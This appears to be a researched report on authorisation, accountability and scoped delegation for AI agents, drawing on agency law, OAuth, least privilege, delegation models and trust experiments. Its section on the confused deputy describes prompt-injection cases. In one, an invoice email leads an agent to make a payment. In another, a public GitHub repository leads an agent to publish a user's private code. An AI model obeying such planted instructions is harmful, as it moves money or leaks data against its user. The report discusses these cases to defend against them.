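# Accountability and authorisation limits for autonomous software acting on others' behalf

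## Terms for software that acts for someone else

Software has acted on people's behalf in small ways for decades. A bank's program, for example, pays a tenant's rent each month on the tenant's instruction. Newer programs take on less strictly defined tasks, such as comparing products, filling in order forms, answering messages and moving money. Some hold assets outright and pay them out under rules written into their code. Lawyers, security engineers and blockchain developers all have terms for these arrangements, but "agent", "token" and "contract" each have at least two meanings across these fields.

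*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a program asked to buy two pints of blueberries from a particular shop for no more than $4 a pint. The person who wants the berries is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the software acts. The program that places the order is the software agent. The shop and the bank that handles the payment are third parties. The instructions leave open whether the program may accept a $6 delivery fee, and who pays if it orders 200 pints by mistake. Courts have dealt with the same questions about human go-betweens for centuries, and most of the vocabulary comes from that body of law.

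### How the law treats a human agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard statement of agency law in the United States. It summarises judge-made law and is not itself binding, but courts regularly follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the human agent must put the principal's interests first.

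The definition requires control but not payment, so a volunteer can be an agent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes a case in which a sponsor had given a website operator $8,000. The sponsor hoped to benefit but had no right to decide what the operator published, and the judges agreed that the sponsor was not responsible for the operator's posts.

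Once the relationship exists, the human agent can commit the principal to contracts the principal has never seen. Desai and Riedl point out that principals could otherwise keep the bargains that turned out well and disown the rest, and soon nobody would deal with their agents.

The extent of the power depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the human agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Express authority is the part the principal spelled out, and implied authority covers whatever else the job needs. *Agency Law* (2025), a chapter of an open casebook for law students, gives some easy examples. Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. An assistant who is given $5 and asked for a cup of coffee probably may not buy a $12,000 espresso machine.

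Desai and Riedl describe a harder, intermediate case in which an assistant is told only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over rivals at $100 and $75. They think implied authority likely covers the choice, since the principal stressed the urgency and did not say how to send the document.

A court may find that a person had authority to sign some documents in a transaction but not others. In a Nebraska case, Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, and in 2005 he signed the papers that admitted her to a nursing home. One of them was an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration and give up the right to go to court. The state's supreme court held in 2009 that he had authority to sign what admission required, but not the optional agreement. Online checkouts similarly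 bundle optional terms with necessary ones.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. In the casebook's example, the owner of a petrol station has told an attendant, Paul, to sell only fuel and car washes, but tells a customer that Paul can help with anything. If Paul then sells the customer two air fresheners, the sale probably binds the owner. A sale of the land under the station probably would not, because no reasonable customer would believe that an attendant could make it. A stranger who bought the uniform online cannot bind the owner at all, because the owner did nothing to create the impression of authority. Under the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, so a principal who withdraws actual authority may still have to honour deals with third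 parties who had no reason to know of the withdrawal.

A 2006 dispute over scrap railcars showed the limits of the doctrine. A man emailed the railway company CSX from an address at the domain of a firm named Recovery Express and said he wanted to buy old cars. CSX let him dismantle and haul them away, but his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. He held no formal position at Recovery Express, which let him use its premises and email because its officers had an interest in another firm he represented, Interstate Demolition. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if a company email address were enough, the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. DeMott sees the case as a familiar pattern of "a careless principal and a credulous third party, linked by a devious agent."

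A principal can also approve an act afterwards. This is called ratification, and it has the same effect as if the authority had existed from the start. The principal must know the material facts and accept the particular act. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and took the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting that payment. A Colorado appeals court refused to draw that conclusion without more facts. DeMott also notes that the rule can unfairly favour the principal because it resembles a free option. The principal can see how prices move before deciding, while the third party passes up other offers, thinking the deal is done.

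If a human agent exceeds their actual authority, and there is neither apparent authority nor ratification, the principal generally owes the third party nothing. Whether or not the principal is bound, the agent has breached a duty to the principal, even if the agent made an honest mistake, which DeMott thinks is often the case. According to Desai and Riedl, the agent may be personally liable for the deal, lose reimbursement and pay, and owe punitive damages if the breach was disloyal.

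### Why software fits badly

Agency law assumes that the agent is a person. A program cannot agree to act for anyone, owe a duty of loyalty, or be sued, and it has no assets to lose. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott concludes that a program can be neither principal nor agent in the legal sense, and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was acting for their own purposes, but on this view the user of a program has no such defence, because a program has no purposes of its own.

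Desai and Riedl agree that the legal rules do not carry over directly, partly because agency law controls people's behavior largely through the threat of liability, and a program does not respond to that threat. They think software is better in one respect, because its designers can make it report to the principal and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. They therefore treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against.

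Not everyone accepts the typewriter comparison. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) notes that the Restatement calls programs instruments only "at present", and he cites scholars on both sides. An article in Communications of the ACM argued that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would protect both the people who use them and the people who deal with them. Kolt mentions a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. But he also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who objects that a principal is not liable for acts outside actual and apparent authority, so the more erratic the program's behaviour, the more easily its user can disclaim it. The third party would then be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. This objection seems serious, at least while software has no assets or insurance of its own.

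Courts have begun to decide such cases, and Air Canada has already been held responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. "Principal" and "third party" are still useful terms for discussing software, as long as nobody assumes they settle the legal question.

### Identity, permission and keys

CSX's mistake with the railcars has a counterpart in computer security. Authentication is establishing who or what is making a request. Authorisation is a grant of permission, or the check that a request falls within one. The email did come from an account at Recovery Express, but CSX treated that as evidence that the firm had permitted the man to buy railcars. The same confusion is easy to make in computer systems. A credential is any data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or permission, and a single credential, such as a password, often serves as evidence of both.

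The problem is harder when the software itself determines what to request. An AI agent is a software agent in which a language model chooses the steps, instead of following steps written in advance. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a browser or a payment function. It requests one, an ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. A fixed script for buying blueberries fails if the shop renames the product, while an AI agent can look for the new name or choose a different fruit.

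OpenAI's Operator, an early example from January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person does. A program that uses a seller's ordinary website this way may look like any other customer. This complicates Desai and Riedl's argument that software cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation, and that programming interfaces, the structured channels through which one program sends requests to another, can keep software in check. Their approach works where the seller runs such an interface and requires software to use it.

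If that program logs in with its principal's password, it can do nearly everything the principal can. OAuth, a widely used standard, is designed to avoid this. Suppose a shopping app needs access to someone's grocery account. The app sends the account holder to the grocer's own login page, so the password never reaches the app. The grocer then lists the permissions the app has requested, such as reading past orders and placing new ones. If the account holder approves, the grocer issues the app an access token, a piece of data that the app attaches to each later request. The grocer checks that the token is still valid and covers the request. Tokens usually expire, and the account holder can typically withdraw the permission earlier without changing the password. The protection depends on which permissions the grocer offers, and a token that allows the app to place orders may carry no limit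 on price.

Blockchains have no equivalent of the grocer or the bank. A private key is a very large secret number. Software derives from it a public key, which anyone may see, and the system's security depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A wallet is the software or device that stores keys and signs with them. The assets themselves are entries on the blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers copy and extend under shared rules. Transactions are added in batches, each containing a digital fingerprint of the batch before. To move assets from an ordinary account, the owner signs a transfer, and the computers check the signature and the balance. They do not check who was holding the key, so they treat the owner, a thief and an AI agent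 with a copy of the key the same way. Possession of the key therefore serves as both authentication and authorisation.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or transfers assets by its own rules when someone calls it. One could hold the payment for the blueberries, release it to the grower when the buyer signs for the delivery, and return it if the buyer asks for it back after a week. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the same code and must reach the same result. The program cannot start itself, and it has no information about the delivery unless someone sends it. People can also give a smart contract an allowance to draw on assets in their wallets. Despite the name, a smart contract is not necessarily a legal contract, and it need not involve AI.

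### The claim under examination

Autonomy here means the range of decisions software makes without a person deciding at that moment. Confidence is how much a principal or a third party expects the software to act acceptably and is willing to rely on it. The claim is that more autonomy can lower confidence unless three things come with it.

- Scope: explicit limits on what the software may do, including the actions it may take, the resources and amounts it may use, how long the permission lasts and whether it may pass the permission on. For the blueberries, this would mean one shop, two pints, $4 a pint and perhaps a deadline.
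- Evidence: something that shows, for each act, that the principal authorised it, in a form that the shop or the bank can check.
- Responsibility: a person or organisation that must answer for the result, whether by explaining it, by paying for the loss or both. If 200 pints arrive, somebody knows in advance that the bill is theirs.

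## Autonomy and confidence

A bank program that pays a tenant's rent every month runs unsupervised but has almost no autonomy, because the tenant set the amount, date and payee in advance. It is an example of automation, which *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines as a machine independently doing something that a person used to do. The term covers thermostats as well as autopilots and does not imply that the machine makes many choices. An AI agent that chooses the shop, brand and delivery slot is also automation, but it has far more autonomy.

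### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a firm's AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have much autonomy at one stage and little at another. For example, a shopping program might search every shop on its own but leave the purchase to its principal.

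*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or other AI agent that made the request. The paper names each of its five levels after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | Role of the user | What this might mean for the blueberries |
|---|---|---|
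| 1 | Operator: plans and decides, and calls on the software for help | The shopper browses, and the program compares prices on request |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The program fills the basket, and the shopper edits it |
| 3 | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback while the software leads | The program chooses a shop and asks whether frozen berries would do |
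| 4 | Approver: steps in only in risky situations specified in advance | The program orders alone, but asks first if the total is above $10 |
| 5 | Observer: can only monitor | The program orders whenever the fridge is empty, and the shopper reads the log |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can give a very capable model little autonomy by making it ask before every step. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse case, a program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. It has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little harm.

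Permission is also separate from autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which software may be allowed to take part in an action but not to complete it alone. At one level, the software can propose a payment but cannot make it. At the next, it can pay after a person approves, and at the one above that, it can pay alone within set limits. The highest level also lets it pass limited authority on to other software. A program that may spend $1,000 with approval therefore has more permission but less autonomy than one that may spend $5 without approval.

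Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks single scales of this kind mislead designers by suggesting that more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes. An airbag is highly automated and allows almost no human control, since nobody has time to intervene, but a surgical robot is also highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than a bare hand would. Some of his examples are limits built into machines, such as a jet's reverse thrusters, which engage only once a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. This limit takes no useful control away from the pilot. If limits on software can work the same way, a principal can have a program that is both useful and under control.

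### Confidence, trust and reliance

People can have confidence in software that does not deserve it, and can refuse to use software that does. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, distinguishes between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of handing over the task. Trustworthiness is what the machine can actually do.

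Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may distrust a program that the employer requires everyone to use. Confidence, as defined earlier, includes both the expectation and the willingness to act on it. It therefore falls between trust and reliance as Lee and See define them, and it is distinct from trustworthiness.

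Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches a system's capability. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and gave up much of the benefit. Trust can also be more or less specific. A shopper may reasonably trust a program to compare prices while refusing to let it pay.

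The claim under examination could mean that people will lose confidence as software gains autonomy, or that they should, given how the software is likely to perform. The usual argument for the claim supports the second version much better than the first.

### Why more autonomy could deserve less confidence

Each new freedom given to a program adds possible actions that the principal did not consider when giving the instructions. A program that may order from only one shop can make mistakes only in its orders from that shop. If it may choose any shop, it can also pick a fraudulent one, and if it may send messages, it can give away the buyer's address.

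Autonomy also removes checks. Someone who reads each order before it is sent can catch a mistaken order for 200 pints of blueberries. At level 5 in the table, that person sees the order only in the log, after it has been sent.

Finally, errors compound. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the software gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Over ten steps it would be about 90%. To finish 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, the software would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

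The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much review helps. A reviewer who catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. A reviewer who catches and repairs half the mistakes raises it to about 61%.

Both assumptions are too simple. A program can recover from many mistakes, for example by going back after opening the wrong web page or by trying again when it notices a failed payment. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a program that misreads its instructions at the start may carry that misreading through every later step. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small error rates can add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular product.

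*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* concludes that higher levels of autonomy require more rigorous controls. This seems too broad as a general rule, because the calculator program has a high level of autonomy and needs hardly any controls. The need for controls depends on the combination of a program's freedom and its power to do damage.

### A model of when to delegate

Even a program that works perfectly can pursue something slightly different from what its principal wants. For example, a shopping program might favour expensive products because its maker earns a commission. Bengt Holmström introduced a simple economic model of this situation for human delegates. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out the model's standard form.

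The principal needs a decision, which is a number. The best number for the principal depends on the circumstances, called the state. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the delegate can observe it. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the state, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The delegate's ideal decision is higher than the principal's by a fixed amount b, called the bias. No money changes hands, so the principal can control the delegate only by restricting which decisions are available.

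Suppose the decision is how much to spend on the week's groceries, from $0 to $100. The program has checked the prices and the fridge, and its choices are $30 too high, so b is 0.3. The principal has three main options.

- Decide alone. Without knowing the state, the best choice is the middle, $50. The expected loss is the average of (½ − s)² over all states s, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- Delegate without limits. The program always overspends by b, so the loss is always b², here 0.090.
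- Delegate with a cap of 1 − b, here $70. When the right amount is below 1 − 2b, or $40, the cap does not bind and the loss is b². In the remaining cases the program spends exactly $70, and the right amount lies somewhere from $40 to $100.

The expected loss with the cap is the sum of two parts. The first contributes b²(1 − 2b). In the second, the miss ranges evenly from −b to b, which contributes (2/3)b³. The total is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.054 when b is 0.3. Unlimited delegation is thus slightly worse than no delegation, and capped delegation is clearly better than either.

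The cap should be 1 − b because that is the principal's best guess at the right amount when the program stops there. If the program stops at $70, the principal can infer that the right amount is between $40 and $100, and the best single guess is the midpoint, $70. A lower cap would too often block spending the principal would have wanted, and a higher one would allow too much unwanted spending.

How much the cap helps depends on the bias:

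| Bias b | Loss with no delegation | Loss with unlimited delegation | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias b is small, delegation is much better than no delegation, and the cap hardly matters. Unlimited delegation becomes worse than none once b passes about 0.29. At 0.5 the best cap is $50, and the program always spends all of it, which is what the principal would have chosen alone. The model therefore supports the claim only in part, because limits add little when the software has little bias. A principal who knows that the software is badly biased should not let it act without limits, but may accept it with them.

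The cap also leaves one kind of loss untouched. If the week's groceries should cost $20, the program spends $50, well within the limit.

The best form of limit depends on the model's assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, allow more general preferences and find that permitting a single continuous range of decisions is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. When only a few states are possible, Anesi and Seidmann find that the principal should often leave gaps in the range. A program that may spend $20 or $60, but nothing in between, cannot overspend by a little and may settle for $20. They also find that, when the delegate's bias is moderate, the principal can do better with a delegate that cannot tell some states apart than with a fully informed one. More capable software is therefore not automatically better to delegate to if it is aimed at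 the wrong target.

The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, but few people could claim to know an AI agent's bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a simple cap remains the best arrangement when the bias is unknown, provided that the principal's losses grow steeply enough as decisions get worse. Kleiner also notes in *Optimal delegation* that research in this field has mostly studied a single decision along one dimension. An AI agent, however, chooses shops, products, messages and payment methods together.

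Other omissions matter more for software. The delegate in the model never makes a mistake, never falls for a fraudulent seller and cannot get around the cap. Nobody can penalise it for a bad decision, and the model includes no shop or bank that needs to know whether the principal approved. The model therefore supports limiting the scope of a delegate's authority, but it doesn't cover evidence of approval or responsibility for bad decisions.

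### What experiments found about confidence

The psychological version of the claim needs evidence about people. Some of the best-known experiments concern statistical forecasts, which are simpler than AI agents, but people face the same choice of whether to hand over a decision.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, another made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

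Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing only their own results, which were worse, did not reduce people's confidence in themselves by a statistically significant amount.

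The pattern held in a larger experiment, in which 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The human errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the paper's five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among those least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, so their reliance on the two differed even though their trust did not.

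These people lost confidence because they saw errors. The model's autonomy was the same in every group. Before seeing any results, people had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 to 2.70 in the first study). Similarly, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment and points to the widespread use of search engines and recommendation services. People do not seem to dislike handing decisions to machines in general, so any effect of autonomy on confidence probably depends on what they have seen go wrong.

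People are more willing to use a model when they have some control over its forecasts, though. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted high-school students' scores on a maths test. Among those who had to choose between using a model's forecasts unchanged and relying on their own, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, and 73% among those who could override 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both of these groups predicted more accurately than the first, mainly because more of them used the model.

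A further experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could make no adjustment, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. The model missed by 17.5 points on average, so a 2-point adjustment gave people almost no control over the result, yet they chose the model nearly as often as when they could adjust by 10 points. In another experiment, people who had been able to make adjustments kept their confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes.

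This supports the idea that people want some control over what software does, but a token control can produce as much confidence as a real one. That was harmless in these experiments because people had too little confidence in the model to begin with. The maker of a bad AI agent could use a token control to win confidence the agent does not deserve. The experiments also do not test the claim directly. Being able to adjust a forecast differs from setting limits in advance, and none of the experiments varied whether there was a record of permission or someone to answer for losses.

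### What users of AI agents do

More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running computer code. By default it asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

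Experienced users also interrupted the software more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the software starts until it stops) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action beforehand to letting the software run and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the work uninterrupted. Low interruption rates could mean that people are watching and satisfied, or that they are not watching.

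The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were becoming more willing to let existing software work without interruption. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

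Confidence rose along with autonomy, apparently because users gained experience. This seems to count against the psychological version of the claim, but there are several reasons for caution. People who had bad experiences with Claude Code presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Some users may have changed a default setting only because it annoyed them. The users are also mostly writing software, so they can test the result and often undo a mistake, whereas someone whose AI agent has sent money to the wrong account may be unable to get it back.

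Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by AI agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from software with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Confidence may have grown partly because these limits were already in place. The company's model rated each action for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, and the two ratings often differed. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, whereas moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. The ratings are rough because the model had only partial information about each system and some actions may have been simulations.

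### Confidence without limits, and limits without good reason for confidence

A good record can evidently raise confidence without new restrictions. People step into lifts without knowing what rules the controller follows, and few of them would feel safer with an operator inside. Some blockchain developers go further and hold that code deserves more trust if nobody can alter it.

The lift is a less simple counterexample than it looks, because something like evidence and responsibility still supports the passenger's trust. Shneiderman lists the institutions that support trust in mature technologies, including regulators, professional bodies, auditors and insurers that compensate for failures. A passenger never has to think about them. Lee and See similarly observe that people trust engineers they do not know because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

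Lee and See also give a reason why a record alone may be a weak basis for trust. They distinguish three kinds of supporting information: how well a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile, which would explain why people in the forecasting experiments, who knew little about the model except its results, abandoned it so readily. A principal can learn something about how the software works from clear limits, and a company that must pay for failures has a visible reason to prevent them. Neither replaces good performance, but both could keep confidence from collapsing at the first mistake.

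Limits can also give people false reassurance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an overview of definitions and scales, warns of over-reliance even at the lowest level of autonomy, where a person remains in charge. Requiring approval carries the same risk. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of an AI agent's requests for permission. That rate would be fine if people read the requests, but repeated requests give them good reason to stop reading.

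Real control had a similar effect in one of the forecasting experiments, in which 1,040 people predicted how states ranked by airline passengers. When Dietvorst and colleagues let some of them override 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, the share who chose the model rose from 47% to 77%. But this group was no more accurate than people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, partly because those who used it often overrode it by too much.

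## Scope: the limits on what software may do

The cap in the delegation model limited only the week's grocery spending. Limits on real software have to cover more than money, and scope has at least seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it limits | For the blueberries |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operations the software may perform | Place an order, but not change the account's password |
| Resource | The accounts, files or services it may use | One shop and one payment card |
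| Argument values | The details it fills in on each request | Blueberries, at most $4 a pint, to the home address |
| Amount | Totals over the whole job | Two pints |
| Time | When the permission starts and ends | Until Friday, or until the order goes through |
| Purpose | What the action is for | Restocking the fridge |
| Onward delegation | Which permissions it may pass on | Another program may compare prices but not buy |

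Current systems handle the upper rows much better than the lower ones. An OAuth permission typically covers an action and a kind of resource, such as reading files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them, how many requests the software may make, or whether the permission ends when the task does. Purpose is especially hard to enforce, since a request to read a file looks the same whatever its reason. Designers usually replace it with something a program can check, such as a list of the files and actions the task should need.

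### Least privilege

The usual rule for choosing limits is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. The rule limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, because it does not depend on why the software went wrong.

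Few organisations follow the principle of least privilege closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents add to the temptation to grant too much access. They are useful because they can choose their own steps, so developers tend to give them many tools at the outset.

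A task may have no single least permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of a program that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient permission covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that can change data, while another is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the principal worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and found the same problem in 30–33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph (the interface to Microsoft's online services) and 3.2% of those for Google. It is not known how often AI agents in actual use face this choice.

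Xu also asked six leading models to choose among permissions that were all sufficient for the task. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they avoided any option that was strictly larger than necessary. But in 22% of the decisions, another option was at least as good as the one they chose on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Models seem to do worse when they aren't given a list of options. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 AI agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a study in which leading models had to work out which permissions a task required. They left out necessary permissions and granted unused or sensitive ones. A principal who lets a model set its own limits should therefore expect some to be too broad and others too narrow.

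### The confused deputy

A computer system can record permissions in two main ways. An access list belongs to a resource and records who may use it, so the system checks who is making the request. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it, like a key to one room, so the system checks only what the requester presents.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy explains why the difference matters with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing file, according to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university. One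 customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, which it did, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

Every check worked as designed. The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system could not detect that the customer had requested this write. The University of Texas lecture notes *Confused Deputy* describe the compiler as having authority from two sources, the user and the administrator. Capabilities keep the two separate. The customer would have to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, and could not have opened the billing file.

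An AI agent that reads other people's text can fail in the same way. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent follows it and passes the job to a finance sub-agent, without passing on the original task's read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

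Engineers call planting such instructions prompt injection. Hardy's customer had to use a field meant for file names, but a language model receives its principal's instructions and the contents of the inbox as one stream of text, and may act on either.

Capabilities help only if the AI agent receives few of them. An outsider can still prompt an agent that holds capabilities for both the inbox and payments to combine them. If the agent has only the inbox capability while it writes the summary, the planted instruction cannot trigger a payment. Surapani and colleagues found no framework for AI agents that applies this restriction from end to end.

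Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository (a shared folder of code) led an AI agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack was possible partly because the agent's access token allowed too much. GitHub's "classic" token can give an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack.

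Models have since become harder to fool, though attackers still succeed. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In another benchmark, the rates for six leading models ranged from 13% to 43%. The broad GitHub token was still available in October 2026, so a user could still set up the same combination of permissions.

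### Passing permission on

When one AI agent hands part of a job to another, the usual rule is attenuation: it may narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it. If S(parent) is the set of everything the parent may do, then

S(child) ⊆ S(parent).

Applied at every step, the rule keeps the whole delegation chain within what the principal first allowed. Muruaga's version describes a scope by its resources R, actions A, data classes D and forbidden combinations of actions X. A sub-agent receives whatever its parent's scope and its own role have in common:

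(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

If the parent may read and send in both the inbox and the calendar, and the scheduler role allows reading and writing only in the calendar, the sub-agent may only read the calendar. The last term is a union because prohibitions add up along the chain. *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, enforces the rule by refusing any request for wider permission rather than reducing it to what is allowed.

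The subset rule works for permissions that software can use repeatedly without using them up, but not for money. Suppose a principal gives an AI agent $300 for a party, and the agent passes the work to two sub-agents, one for food and one for decorations, each with a $300 limit. Both limits satisfy the rule because neither exceeds the agent's own, yet together the sub-agents can spend $600. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that one recent proposal for delegation tokens has this gap. Its spending ceiling cannot rise along the chain, but the ceiling applies to each token separately, so something else has to track the total.

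The parent can close the gap by dividing the money or by keeping a shared counter.

| Arrangement | Most they can spend | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A $300 limit for each | $600 | Breaks the principal's limit |
| $180 for food, $120 for decorations | $300 | Money left over from food cannot go to decorations |
| One shared counter that starts at $300 | $300 | Nobody can spend without reaching the counter |

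*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that a tree of agents, however deep, spends no more than the budget at the top if each parent's own costs plus its children's budgets never exceed the parent's budget.

With a shared counter, the food sub-agent might reserve $180 of a $300 balance, leaving $120. If the decorations sub-agent then tries to reserve $150, the reservation fails. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step. Otherwise both sub-agents could read a balance of $300 before either had reserved anything.

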